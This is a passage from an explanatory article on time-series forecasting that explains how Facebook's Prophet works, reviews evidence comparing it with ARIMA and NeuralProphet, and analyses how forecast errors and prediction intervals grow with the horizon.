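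Facebook's *Modeling Holidays* explains that the holiday list must contain future dates as well as past ones. If an event has no future date, Prophet estimates its past effect but leaves it out of the forecast, which is useful for a one-off promotion. The dates must also match those in the data. In a weekly series dated by Sundays, a holiday listed on a Monday has no effect.

Seasonal and holiday effects are additive by default, so a slow weekday lowers the shop's forecast by 8 orders whether the trend is at 100 or 400. With the multiplicative setting, effects are proportional to the trend, so a 4% reduction would lower the forecast by 4 orders when the trend is at 100 and by 16 when it is at 400.

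### Growth towards a ceiling

For growth that must eventually level off, such as the number of Facebook users in a country, Prophet has a logistic trend. Without changepoints, it is

$$g(t)=\frac{C(t)}{1+\exp\!\big(-k(t-m)\big)}$$

C(t) is the capacity, the level at which growth stops, and m is now the date at which a trend with constant capacity reaches half that capacity. Changepoints alter the rate k as before. At each changepoint, the software also adjusts m so that k(t − m) is the same just before and after the change, which keeps the curve continuous.

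According to Facebook's *Forecasting Growth*, users must supply the capacity for every past and future date, based on data or knowledge of the market, because Prophet does not estimate it. The capacity may rise over time, for example as more people get internet access. Users can also set a floor other than zero.

Early data often reveal very little about the ceiling, which is a good reason to ask the user for it. For example, two products that both have k = 0.02 per day have nearly the same early values if one has a capacity of 1,000 and reaches half of it on day 200, and the other has a capacity of 2,000 and reaches half of it on day 235.

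| Day | Capacity 1,000 | Capacity 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 50 | 47 | 48 |
| 400 | 982 | 1,929 |

With any noise in the data, nobody could tell the two curves apart on day 50. A long forecast from that date would mostly reflect the capacity the user chose.

### Priors and the fit

Real trends seldom come with known changepoints. Facebook's *Trend changepoints* describes how Prophet finds them: it spaces 25 potential changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the history, then discourages the model from using them. It does this with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before the data come in. The prior on each rate change is a Laplace distribution:

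$$p(\delta_j)=\frac{1}{2\tau}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\delta_j|}{\tau}\right)$$

The Laplace prior on changes in the trend's growth rate has a sharp peak at zero, and τ (0.05 by default) sets its width. Seasonal and holiday coefficients have normal priors centred on zero. *Automatic Forecasting Procedure* (Duong, Taylor and Letham, 2026), the manual for the R version, gives a default scale of 10 for both, and the same three changepoint defaults as Facebook's documentation.

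Prophet then looks for the parameter values with the highest probability given both the data and the priors. This is maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, and the software runs it in Stan, a programming language for statistical models. For a linear trend and a given noise level σ, it amounts to minimising

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t\big(y_t-\hat y_t\big)^2+\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j|\delta_j|+\frac{1}{2\times10^2}\Big(\sum_i\beta_i^2+\sum_i\kappa_i^2\Big)$$

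where β stands for all the wave coefficients. There are also weak priors on k, m and the noise. The first term measures how badly the curve misses the data, and the others are penalties.

The absolute value in the second term keeps most changepoints unused. Replacing one bend with ten bends a tenth of the size leaves an absolute penalty unchanged, but it would cut a squared penalty by 90%, so with a squared penalty the fit would tend to spread every change over many dates.

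The value of τ is in Prophet's internal units. Before fitting, Prophet divides the series by its largest absolute value (still the default, according to the release notes in *pypi prophet 1.1.5*) and rescales time so that the history runs from 0 to 1. A rate change of 0.05 therefore changes the trend by 5% of the series' maximum over the whole history. For 300 days of orders with a maximum of 220, that is a rate change of 0.05 × 220 / 300, or about 0.037 orders per day. The shop's change of −0.3 is about eight times as large, but 100 days of data after the bend easily outweigh the penalty.

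The default scale of 10 for seasonal coefficients barely restricts them on a series whose maximum is 1, so the seasonal curve follows the data about as closely as its waves allow.

A MAP fit in Prophet produces a single value for each parameter. It takes less than a second, according to the launch post (Taylor and Letham, 2017). Users who want to know how uncertain the seasonal pattern is can instead have Stan draw a few hundred samples from the full distribution, which takes minutes.

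### Time as the only input

Suppose the shop received 20 more orders on day 299 than the fitted curve predicted. Prophet's forecast for day 300 is still 227. With a coefficient of 0.6, the regression with ARIMA errors from the previous section would forecast 239. Refitting Prophet with day 299 included would shift the curve a little, but Prophet would give that point no more weight than any older one.

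Taylor and Letham deliberately treat forecasting as curve-fitting, and they acknowledge that they "give up some important inferential advantages" of a generative model such as ARIMA. A generative model here is one that describes how each value arises from earlier ones. If deviations from the curve tend to persist, such a model forecasts the next few steps better than the curve does.

Modeling the errors as autoregressive can also improve the estimate of the curve. Suppose a heatwave raises orders for twenty days. With autoregressive errors, the fit can account for most of that run as one disturbance that fades slowly. Prophet assumes independent errors, so it treats each of the twenty days as separate evidence that the curve should be higher, and the trend may bend to follow them.

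The missing autoregression matters less as the horizon grows. In the shop's case, the ARIMA correction changes the forecast by 12 orders on the first day and by about 0.1 by the tenth. For a forecast three months ahead, leaving it out barely affects Prophet's accuracy, provided that the curve is right.

### What an analyst gains

Prophet treats each observation as a date and a value, so the dates do not have to be evenly spaced. An analyst can delete a faulty reading, whereas ARIMA needs an empty row in its place. Prophet can also fit data recorded at truly irregular times, which ordinary ARIMA cannot.

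Prophet can also combine several seasonal patterns. According to Duong and colleagues, it adds a weekly pattern if the history covers at least two weeks and observations are less than seven days apart, and a daily pattern if the history covers at least two days and observations are less than a day apart.

The main gain is that the settings correspond to things an analyst may actually know:

- the size of the market (capacity)
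- the date of a product launch (a changepoint)
- which holidays matter in which country
- how much the trend and the seasonal pattern tend to vary (the prior scales)

Users can also plot each fitted curve separately, so someone who knows the subject but not statistics can check whether it makes sense, which would be hard to do from a table of ARIMA coefficients. Taylor and Letham plotted the curves for views of the Wikipedia page of Peyton Manning, an American football player. The weekly curve was higher on Sundays and Mondays, the day of a typical game and the day after. The yearly curve rose during the football season, and the trend turned down after he retired.

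When Taylor and Letham published Prophet, they had only anecdotal evidence that these adjustments make forecasts more accurate.

Prophet can forecast any moment, but its forecasts can be unreliable for times of day or days of the week that never occur in the history. Facebook's *Sub-daily data* demonstrates this with temperatures from Yosemite National Park. After a fit to readings from only midnight to 6 a.m., forecasts for the full day fluctuated far more than the recorded temperatures, because the data did not constrain the daily curve for the other 18 hours. Forecasting only the hours that the history covers avoids this problem. Likewise, a model fitted only to weekdays should not be used to forecast weekends.

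### Slow response to a new trend

By default, Prophet places no changepoints in the last 20% of the history. Facebook says this leaves enough data to estimate the final slope and keeps the trend from following fluctuations at the end of the series. It also makes Prophet slow to respond when the trend does change. Taylor and Letham saw this when forecasting the number of events people created on Facebook each day. One of their three test forecasts began soon after the trend had changed, and it continued the old trend. With three more months of data, the fitted trend changed slope.

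To see how large the error can be, suppose the shop's history ends on day 220, only 20 days after growth slowed from 0.5 to 0.2. The last potential changepoint is at about day 176, so the model cannot place a bend on day 200. The owner could add a changepoint there by hand, but the prior would still apply to it. The table gives the estimated final slope and the resulting trend for day 300, assuming that daily noise has a standard deviation of 5 orders and that the rest of the fit is correct.

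| Settings | Final slope | Trend on day 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 0.44 | 242 |
| Changepoint at day 200, τ = 0.05 | 0.39 | 239 |
| Changepoint at day 200, τ = 0.5 | 0.22 | 222 |
| Correct values | 0.20 | 220 |

Specifying the exact date barely helps on its own, because 20 days of data are not enough to outweigh the default penalty. The owner must also raise τ, but a larger τ makes the slope more sensitive to noise. The slope estimate from those 20 days has a standard error of about 0.09, and an error of that size changes the forecast by 9 orders by day 300. A real fit would differ somewhat from this calculation, since the other changepoints and the seasonal terms would also adjust.

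Prophet extends the final slope unchanged to the end of the forecast, so an error of 0.2 in the slope puts the forecast off by 2 orders after ten days and 73 after a year. It simulates future trend changes only to set the width of its prediction intervals.

### Short histories

One year of data contains each date only once, so a model cannot separate a yearly pattern from noise or a temporary rise. Taylor and Letham's first test forecast had one year of history and slightly overfitted the yearly pattern. The current software avoids this by adding a yearly pattern automatically only when the history covers at least two years.

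That rule causes a problem for the ice-cream kiosk, much as `auto.arima`'s rules did. Prophet measures the length of the data from the first date to the last. The kiosk's 24 monthly figures run from 1 January 2024 to 1 December 2025, which is 700 days, so Prophet would fit a trend with no July peak unless the owner switched on the yearly pattern.

Ten pairs of waves have 20 coefficients, but monthly data contain only twelve dates in each year, so many curves can pass through the same twelve points and differ widely between them. Facebook advises making only monthly forecasts from monthly data, or replacing the waves with twelve indicator variables, one for each month.

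### NeuralProphet

Users who wanted Prophet's components together with some memory of recent values got both in NeuralProphet, a separate package by researchers at Stanford, Facebook, Monash University and Skoltech. Triebe, Hewamalage and colleagues (2021), in *NeuralProphet*, keep the piecewise trend, Fourier seasonality and holiday effects, and add terms for past values of the series and of other variables. For a forecast i steps ahead, the autoregressive part is

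$$A_i=\sum_{j=1}^{p}w_{ij}\,y_{t-j}$$

where y_{t−1} is the latest observation and p is the number of lags. Each horizon has its own weights, so this is a direct forecast. A model with 30 lags and 15 steps has 450 of them. Despite the name, the standard version of this component is linear. Users can add hidden layers, which allow it to represent nonlinear dynamics. They also have to ask for lags in the first place, since by default the package uses only trend and seasonality.

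NeuralProphet uses lagged values as inputs, which makes it less tolerant of missing data than Prophet. With 10 lags and a 3-step forecast, one missing value would make 13 training examples unusable, so NeuralProphet fills short gaps by interpolation.

Triebe and colleagues report that NeuralProphet's errors at short and medium horizons were 55 to 92% lower than Prophet's. They tuned neither program and used public series on energy, the environment, the economy and human activity, most with around 10,000 observations. For each series, they used five overlapping test periods, each covering 10% of the data, and fitted the models once per period. The table shows average MASE, scaled by the one-step naive error.

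| Model | 1 step | 3 steps | 15 steps | 60 steps | Whole test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | | | | | 8.54 |
| NeuralProphet, no lags | | | | | 8.49 |
| NeuralProphet, 30 lags | 0.62 | 0.99 | 2.07 | | |
| NeuralProphet, 120 lags | 0.62 | 0.94 | 1.97 | 3.77 | |

The headline percentages come from comparing Prophet's 8.54 with figures of 0.62 to 3.77 for NeuralProphet with lags, but the two models performed different tasks. Prophet forecast the entire test period at once, which is 1,000 steps for a series of 10,000 observations. NeuralProphet with lags received each new observation as it arrived and forecast at most 60 steps ahead. Anyone using Prophet for 60-step forecasts would normally refit it as data came in, so the test probably overstates the difference in practice.

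Without lags, the two programs were equally accurate, so the improvement came from the autoregression and not from the new fitting method. Hidden layers made little difference one step ahead, but at 60 steps they reduced the error from 3.77 to between 3.03 and 3.07.

The results behind these averages also vary widely by subject. On energy data, Prophet scored 11.13, against 3.78 for the linear 120-lag model at 60 steps. On human activity, which has strong seasonal patterns, Prophet scored 1.11 and the 120-lag model 1.38, even though Prophet had the longer horizon. Triebe and colleagues suggest either program for long-range forecasts.

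The test dates from 2021, before pretrained forecasters were in common use. It is good evidence that lags help a Prophet-style model over short horizons, but it did not include ARIMA, so it doesn't show whether NeuralProphet uses lags any better than an ARIMA model would.

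## ARIMA and Prophet tested on the same series

ARIMA outperforms Prophet in the largest tests comparing the two. Most of Prophet's wins come from tests on one or a few series, often against an ARIMA model that could not represent a pattern that Prophet could. Each model's setup therefore matters as much as its score.

### Facebook's own test

Taylor and Letham compared Prophet with four automatic methods on one series, the daily count of Facebook events. They made forecasts from nine dates, one per quarter after the first year of data, and measured MAPE at horizons up to 180 days. With its default settings, Prophet had the lowest error at every horizon.

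The ARIMA forecasts, made with `auto.arima`, contained no seasonality, although the series has clear weekly and yearly cycles. They also had large errors when the trend had changed shortly before the forecast date. Taylor and Letham do not say what seasonal period they gave the function. With a period of 7, it could at least have captured the weekly cycle, as exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive method did.

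Dynamic harmonic regression, with Fourier terms for the weekly and yearly cycles, would have been a better ARIMA model to compare with Prophet. Taylor and Letham mention something close to it in a footnote, but object that adding seasonal variables makes ARIMA extremely slow to fit and takes expertise that novices lack. The point about novices is fair, and the test shows roughly what an untrained analyst would have got from `auto.arima` in 2017, but it is weak evidence about ARIMA with Fourier terms. Prophet's win over TBATS is more impressive, because Taylor and Letham gave TBATS both a weekly and a yearly pattern.

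The nine forecast dates also provide less evidence than nine independent tests would, because the 180-day forecasts overlap by about half and together cover only two and a half years of one series. Taylor and Letham had developed Prophet over many rounds of forecasting Facebook's data, and they chose this series because it had the features they built Prophet to handle.

### More than 100,000 series

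Nixtla ran a far larger comparison, using more than 100,000 series drawn from the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, a tourism collection, and the Peyton Manning page views that Taylor and Letham had used as an example. AutoARIMA improved on Prophet's MAPE by 17% and its sMAPE by 15%, while Prophet took 37 times as much computing time.

Nixtla has an interest in this result. It sells forecasting software, wrote the AutoARIMA code, and published the test to promote an adapter that lets Prophet users switch to AutoARIMA by changing two lines of code. But it released the code for the experiment, and it tuned Prophet more carefully than many users would, choosing the settings by cross-validation. AutoARIMA selected its orders with an information criterion, as usual.

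Nixtla claims better accuracy only "in most cases", so Prophet presumably won some of them. The mix of data also limits what the averages can show. M4 supplies 100,000 of the series, of which 95,000 are yearly, quarterly or monthly. These have at most one seasonal pattern and no weekly cycle, so Prophet gains nothing from being able to combine several patterns. The test is strong evidence that AutoARIMA is the better default for low-frequency data, but much weaker evidence about daily and hourly data, which make up less than 5% of M4.

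A smaller test by Nixtla does use hourly data. On 16 of M4's hourly series, forecast 48 hours ahead, AutoARIMA had a mean absolute error of 680 and Prophet 1,059. However, Nixtla turned on Prophet's yearly seasonality, which the defaults would have left off because the history was only 700 hours, or 29 days. With so little data, the 20 yearly coefficients can overfit the month and make the forecast very inaccurate. All 80 combinations of settings that Nixtla tried for each series included yearly seasonality. The series also differ in scale by a factor of ten or more, so the largest ones dominate the average error.

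The same test suggests that much of the speed difference comes from tuning Prophet. Prophet took 121 seconds for the 16 series and AutoARIMA took 40, but Prophet's time covers 81 fits per series, one for each of 80 combinations of settings and a final one. At that rate, fitting all 16 series once would have taken about 1.5 seconds. If Nixtla's large experiment used a similar search, the 37-fold difference mostly reflects time spent tuning, and Prophet with its default settings could be faster than AutoARIMA.

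### Food prices, cement and shop sales

Several smaller studies describe their models in detail. *Comparing Prophet and Deep Learning to ARIMA in Forecasting Wholesale Food Prices* (Menculini, Marini and colleagues, 2021) uses an Italian food wholesaler's records to forecast the average price of three products one week ahead, for 62 weeks from the start of 2019 to the first pandemic lockdown. The table shows the root mean squared error in euros.

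| Product | ARIMA | Prophet | Prophet's excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnaroli rice | 0.076 | 0.081 | 7% |
| Gorgonzola | 0.173 | 0.220 | 27% |
| Cured ham | 0.215 | 0.350 | 63% |

This time Prophet's model included a yearly pattern, while the ARIMA models were non-seasonal. Menculini and colleagues also tuned Prophet on a year of validation data and refitted it every week, which they believe gave it an advantage. Prophet was still less accurate, probably because a wholesale price tends to stay close to last week's price, which only ARIMA uses directly. The study doesn't include a naive forecast, so it doesn't show whether ARIMA was more accurate than repeating last week's price.

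In their forecasting textbook, Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos fit three models to quarterly cement production up to the end of 2007 and forecast the next ten quarters. *Chapter 12 Advanced forecasting methods*, a set of notes that works through the example, reports root mean squared errors of 216 for ARIMA, 222 for exponential smoothing and 247 for Prophet. MASE ranks them in the same order. All three models forecast too high, by 161 to 175 on average, so most of the error came from a shortfall in production that none of the models predicted. The differences between the models are small by comparison. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos conclude that Prophet rarely forecasts better than the alternatives. For quarterly data, Nixtla's test is much stronger evidence of this than the cement example, which covers only ten quarters of one series.

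In *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*, Shapiro and Panvelwala (2026) found that ARIMA was more accurate on one series and Prophet on the other. They forecast a year of daily values for Tesla's share price and for a retailer's total sales, after taking logarithms. On the share price, ARIMA's root mean squared error was 0.064 and Prophet's was 0.098. On retail sales, Prophet's error was 0.121, compared with 0.274 for the best ARIMA model and 0.312 for one with a weekly pattern. None of the ARIMA models included a yearly pattern, which is a severe handicap when forecasting a year of seasonal sales.

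A more basic problem with this study is that its data do not match their description. Shapiro and Panvelwala list 2,609 daily Tesla prices for 2015 to 2024. That is exactly the number of weekdays in those ten years, although the stock exchange closes on about nine weekdays a year. They give the highest closing price as $363.54, but Tesla closed above $400 in both 2021 and 2024. The retailer's lowest daily sales figure is 316.51 units, which is odd for a shop that sells whole items. Until someone explains these figures, neither result should carry much weight.

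### Electricity demand

Electricity demand is a promising subject for Prophet because it has overlapping cycles. *Comparing SARIMA and Prophet Models for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) uses hourly demand from 2015 to mid-2020. Prophet had lower errors than seasonal ARIMA on all three measures, and its residuals looked more like pure noise. Adding holiday effects made almost no difference. In *Forecasting Electricity Consumption in Malaysia*, Choong and Khalid (2026) also found Prophet more accurate than both seasonal ARIMA and Holt-Winters, a seasonal form of exponential smoothing, for total, domestic and commercial consumption.

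In *Predicting Electricity Consumption in Baghdad Governorate Using SARIMA and FB Prophet Models* (2026), however, seasonal ARIMA had lower error than Prophet on the same three measures.

Prophet's better hourly result is expected because seasonal ARIMA can model only one seasonal period. With a period of 24 hours, it cannot directly represent lower demand on Sundays than on Fridays. The result shows that modeling the extra cycles is useful, but not that Prophet models them better than another method would.

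None of these three studies compared Prophet with dynamic harmonic regression using the same Fourier terms. So for hourly demand, they give a reason to prefer Prophet to a single-season ARIMA model, but not to harmonic regression.

### Cotton's critique

The best-known criticism of Prophet's accuracy is by Peter Cotton, who runs the forecasting site microprediction. In an essay that Data Science Central republished, he says he added Prophet to his own software and was surprised by how poorly it did. He then looked for earlier tests and found few good results.

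Nikolaos Kourentzes ran Prophet on the M3 series and found it between almost 16% and almost 44% worse than exponential smoothing. In a study of sales forecasting by Jung, Kim, Kwak and Park, Prophet came last on every measure. They attributed this partly to Prophet not using recent data points directly. Cotton found some wins for Prophet, on air pollution, bitcoin prices and passenger traffic, but almost all of them involved only one or two series and weak competitors.

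Hideaki Hayashi found that Prophet produced a reasonable seasonal pattern on a series where `auto.arima` did not. When he set ARIMA to include a yearly cycle, it easily beat Prophet. This is only one series, but the reversal is what we would expect if Prophet's advantage in Facebook's test came from ARIMA's lack of a yearly cycle.

Cotton also ran Prophet on hundreds of live series, such as hospital waiting times, traffic speeds and market prices. His main objection is that Prophet can fit too few kinds of curve and extrapolates them too confidently. In one case the latest values were 69, 55, 55, 53, 53, 41, 41, 28, 28 and 35, and Prophet forecast 181 for the next. In another, it forecast negative waiting times at an airport.

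Cotton improved Prophet's forecasts with a crude correction. He set upper and lower limits a few standard deviations beyond the last five values and replaced any forecast outside them with the average of the last three values. With 500 training observations and a forecast 50 steps ahead, this reduced the root mean squared error by 25% in the cases where the rule applied. Such a large improvement from such a simple rule implies that Prophet gives too little weight to the current level of the series.

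Cotton's essay gets two details wrong. He says Taylor and Letham's paper has no comparisons, but the paper includes the nine-date test described above. He also says Prophet does not use the last 20% of the data to estimate the trend, but it only rules out changepoints there.

The usual reply to Cotton, which he raises himself, is that Facebook built Prophet for a narrower class of series. Facebook recommends it for hourly, daily or weekly data with strong multiple seasonalities, known holidays, missing values, changes in trend and natural limits to growth. Many of Cotton's tests used very different data. He first gave Prophet 200 readings of hospital waiting times, taken every 15 minutes. That is about two days of data, which is too little to estimate a weekly cycle and includes the daily cycle only twice. With 400 readings, Prophet followed the daily cycle better. Its forecasts were also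 less accurate than repeating the last observed value one step ahead, but began to be more accurate further out.

The reply is right about much of Cotton's own evidence. It does less to explain the earlier studies, because sales are the kind of business series Facebook intended Prophet for. Facebook also claimed more broadly in its launch announcement that Prophet's default forecasts are often as accurate as those of skilled forecasters but, as Cotton points out, gave no benchmark to support this.

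### Conditions that favour each method

The strength of short-run autocorrelation is the easiest condition to put a number on. Suppose that Prophet and a regression with ARIMA errors have both found the correct trend and seasonal curve, and that each deviation from the curve equals φ times the previous one plus noise. Prophet's one-step error is then the whole deviation, while the ARIMA model's error is only the new noise. The ratio of their root mean squared errors is

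$$\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{ARIMA errors}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{Prophet}}}=\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}$$

The ARIMA model's error is 5% lower with φ = 0.3, which hardly matters, but 20% lower with φ = 0.6 and 56% lower with φ = 0.9. A forecaster who already uses Prophet can estimate φ by correlating each residual with the one before it. The estimate roughly indicates how much ARIMA errors would improve a one-step forecast, although a badly fitting curve also produces correlated residuals.

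The other conditions have a less even basis. Researchers have tested some of them directly, while others follow only from how the models work.

| Condition | Favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strong short-run autocorrelation, forecasts a few steps ahead | ARIMA | Tested on three food prices, and consistent with the formula above |
| Yearly, quarterly or monthly data | ARIMA | Tested on more than 95,000 series |
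| Several seasonal patterns in daily or hourly data | Prophet, over ARIMA with one seasonal period or none | Tested on a few series; not tested against harmonic regression |
| Holidays that change date | Prophet, over ARIMA without holiday variables | Inferred; holiday terms barely helped in the one test of them |
| Many gaps or irregular observation times | Prophet | Inferred |
| Fewer than two yearly cycles of history | Neither | Inferred from the rules that both programs use |

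Prophet's advantage on series with gaps is probably smaller than its reputation suggests. The Italian price series had occasional missing weeks, which Menculini and colleagues filled with the average of the weeks on either side. ARIMA was still more accurate on all three products. Prophet's tolerance of gaps is more likely to matter when long stretches are missing or observations are irregularly spaced.

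Prophet's holiday handling also gives it less of an advantage than it seems to, because ARIMA software accepts the same holiday indicators as extra regressors. Prophet is more convenient because it includes holiday lists for many countries, but building the same list for ARIMA only takes some time and doesn't reduce accuracy. The one load study that switched Prophet's holiday effects on and off found little gain, but it averaged over all hours. Holidays are a small share of the year, so even a large improvement on those days could barely change the average. A business that cares mainly about Christmas or Thanksgiving should measure accuracy on those days separately.

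## What happens to each forecast as the horizon lengthens

Far enough ahead, an ARIMA forecast becomes a constant, a straight line, a repeating seasonal pattern, or a line plus a seasonal pattern. A Prophet forecast extends the fitted curve as far as the user asks. Both methods produce prediction intervals, which widen at different rates and usually leave out some of the uncertainty.

### Return to the mean

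For a stationary autoregressive model with one lag, mean μ and coefficient φ, each further step multiplies the last deviation from the mean by φ. The forecast h steps ahead is therefore

$$\hat y_{T+h}=\mu+\varphi^h\,(y_T-\mu)$$

The forecast misses the errors that arrive in the meantime. An error that arrives j steps before the target date has shrunk by a factor of φʲ by then, so the variance of the forecast error is

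$$\sigma^2\left(1+\varphi^2+\dots+\varphi^{2(h-1)}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. One of the processes that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated has φ = 0.7, a mean of 100 and σ = 2. If the last value is 110, the forecasts are as follows.

| Steps ahead | Forecast | Standard deviation of error | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.0 | 2.00 | 104.4 to 109.6 |
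| 2 | 104.9 | 2.44 | 101.8 to 108.0 |
| 3 | 103.4 | 2.63 | 100.1 to 106.8 |
| 6 | 101.2 | 2.78 | 97.6 to 104.7 |
| 12 | 100.14 | 2.80 | 96.6 to 103.7 |

The series itself has a standard deviation of 2.80, so by step 12 the model's forecast is hardly better than the long-run average. With φ = 0.98, the decay would be much slower, and half of the last observed deviation from the average would remain after 34 steps.

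Forecasts from other stationary models also return to the mean, though not always so smoothly. A model with one moving-average term forecasts the mean from the second step onward, with a constant error variance of σ²(1 + θ²). Forecasts from autoregressive models with several lags can swing above and below the mean as they approach it. Hitchcock's *STAT 520* lecture slides show a three-lag model whose forecast still has a visible cycle 25 years ahead.

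### Lines and repeated seasons

The same reasoning gives the error variance for every ARIMA model:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_h)=\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\psi_j^2$$

Here ψⱼ is the effect of a one-unit error on the series j steps later. In a stationary model these effects fade, so the sum approaches a limit. Differencing makes them permanent, so the sum keeps growing.

| Model | Forecast far ahead | Error variance at step h |
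|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(0,1,0) | The last value | hσ² |
| ARIMA(0,1,0) with drift | A line with the average past slope | hσ², if the drift is known |
| ARIMA(0,2,0) | A line with the latest slope | About σ²h³/3 |
| ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)₁₂ | The last twelve values, repeated | σ² in the first year, 2σ² in the second, 3σ² in the third |

For a random walk with σ = 2, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 6.9 at step 12 and 13.9 at step 48. Moving-average terms change how fast the error variance grows. In the bond-yield model with θ = 0.322, each month after the first adds 1.75σ² to the variance, because the next month's forecast carries forward each error plus about a third of it.

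The seasonal model's forecast variance rises in yearly steps because an unusual March affects only the forecasts for later Marches. The forecast for next December is as uncertain as the forecast for next January. Uncertainty increases only in the second year, when the model uses its own first-year forecasts as inputs.

A model that takes both an ordinary and a seasonal difference continues the latest year's growth as well as its seasonal pattern, so its errors grow much faster. If the model has no other terms, its forecast error variance is 12σ² at twelve months and 60σ² at twenty-four. In practice, such models usually have negative moving-average coefficients, which slow this increase considerably.

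### Prophet's last slope

Prophet extends the trend's last slope unchanged and simulates future changepoints to set the width of its intervals. Taylor and Letham assume that the trend will keep changing as often, and by as much, as it did in the past. If a history of T observations has S potential changepoints, each future step has probability S/T of a change. The size of the change comes from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the average absolute size of the fitted rate changes.

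A Laplace variable with scale λ has a variance of 2λ². Since a change happens only with probability p, each step contributes a rate change with variance 2pλ². A rate change i steps before the target date moves the trend on that date by i times its size, which multiplies the variance by i². Adding up all the steps gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{trend at step }h)\approx 2p\lambda^2\sum_{i=1}^{h}i^2\approx\frac{2p\lambda^2h^3}{3}$$

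The variance of Prophet's simulated trend grows with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the standard deviation by 2.8, compared with 1.4 for a random walk. A changepoint alters the trend's slope, so its effect on the level keeps growing, whereas a shock to a random walk shifts the level only once. An ARIMA model with two ordinary differences has the same cubic growth because its shocks also change the slope.

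Cubic growth can still give narrow intervals if λ is small. The online shop from the section on Prophet has 300 days of history, noise of 5 orders a day and one change in growth, from 0.5 to 0.2. If the fit assigns the whole change to one of the 25 potential changepoints, λ is 0.3 / 25 = 0.012 and p is 25 / 300 = 1/12.

| Days ahead | Standard deviation of simulated trend | Including noise |
|---|---|---|
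| 30 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 365 | 19.7 | 20.3 |

This probably understates the risk. The simulation replaces one large change in 300 days with a small change about every twelve days, and the small changes largely cancel out. If changes of 0.3 arrived at random, in either direction, once every 300 days on average, the trend's standard deviation after a year would be about 70 orders. Prophet's 80% interval of roughly ±26 orders would then contain the outcome only about 45% of the time.

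The shop is not unusual, because Prophet's prior is designed to leave most potential changepoints unused. When the history has no trend changes, λ is close to zero and the interval barely widens, no matter how far ahead the forecast reaches. A larger τ lets the fitted trend bend more often, which raises λ and widens the interval. Taylor and Letham suggest treating very wide intervals as a sign of overfitting.

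By default, the interval also leaves out error in the final slope, because every simulated future starts from the fitted slope as if it were exact. Full sampling would include this uncertainty, but it is slower.

The final slope matters most in a long Prophet forecast. Noise and errors in the seasonal curve stay about the same size at every horizon, but a slope error grows in proportion to h. For the shop, the effect of a slope error of 0.2 orders a day exceeds the noise level of 5 orders after 25 days. The simulated trend changes would take almost 14 years to become as large as this error.

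### Iterated and direct forecasts

ARIMA software normally forecasts one step at a time, using each prediction as an input to the next. A direct forecasting model instead predicts the value at the chosen horizon without the intermediate steps. To forecast twelve months ahead, for example, it is fitted by regressing each month's value on values from at least twelve months earlier.

If the one-step model is right, iteration is more efficient than direct forecasting. In the example with φ = 0.7, the correct coefficient at twelve steps is 0.7¹², or 0.014. With 200 observations, the standard error of this coefficient is about 0.012 when iterated and about 0.12 when estimated directly. The last value was 10 above the mean, so the direct forecast would typically be off by an extra 1.2.

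Iterated forecasts do badly when the one-step model is wrong, because each step repeats the mistake. Suppose monthly inflation is the sum of a slow component, which keeps 95% of its deviation from one month to the next, and unrelated noise of equal variance. A one-lag model would have a coefficient of only 0.475, because the noise weakens the correlation between months. Iterated twelve times, the coefficient falls to about 0.0001, so the model in effect forecasts the mean. Regressing inflation directly on its value twelve months earlier would give the true coefficient of 0.27 and reduce the mean squared error by 7%.

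Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested which problem is worse on real data. They used 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, construction, interest rates and prices. They differenced the series where necessary and fitted autoregressions with 4 lags, 12 lags, or a number chosen by an information criterion. For most series, the forecasts began in 1979, and they re-estimated every model each month using only the data available by then. The table shows the mean squared error of direct forecasts divided by that of iterated forecasts, averaged over the 170 series. Values above 1 favour iteration.

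| Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Chosen by BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Chosen by AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

Iterated and direct forecasts had similar errors up to a year ahead, but at 24 months iterated forecasts had the lower average error with every way of choosing lags. At that horizon, the squared error of direct forecasts was at least 20% higher for a tenth of the series. Direct regressions become less precise at long horizons, and on these data that added more error than iteration did by repeating its mistakes over more steps.

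The exception was the group of 35 series on prices, wages and money. With four lags, direct forecasts of these series had a squared error 13% lower than iterated forecasts at twelve months, but the advantage disappeared with twelve lags. Marcellino and colleagues also fitted ARIMA models to eight of these series and found large moving-average coefficients, as one would expect if noise hides a persistent component. A short autoregression represents such a series badly, a longer one does better, and an ARIMA model can capture it with a single moving-average term.

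Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, use theory and simulations to reach a compatible conclusion. They find that iterated forecasts are more accurate in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may be more accurate when the model's dynamics are wrong. For ordinary monthly series, there is therefore little reason to give up ARIMA's iterated forecasts, provided that the model allows enough lags or a moving-average term. But this evidence covers linear models over at most 24 steps, so it is of little use for judging forecasts of several hundred steps. Small errors can also grow as they pass through a nonlinear model.

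### Why intervals cover too little

The variance formulas above assume that the model is correct and its parameters are known exactly. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) explains that standard time-series intervals usually count only the random errors, whereas ordinary regression intervals at least allow for uncertainty in the estimated coefficients.

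The cost of ignoring parameter uncertainty often grows with the horizon. Consider a random walk with drift, where the forecaster estimates the drift as the average of n past changes. That estimate has a variance of σ²/n, and the forecast multiplies its error by h. The true error variance is therefore

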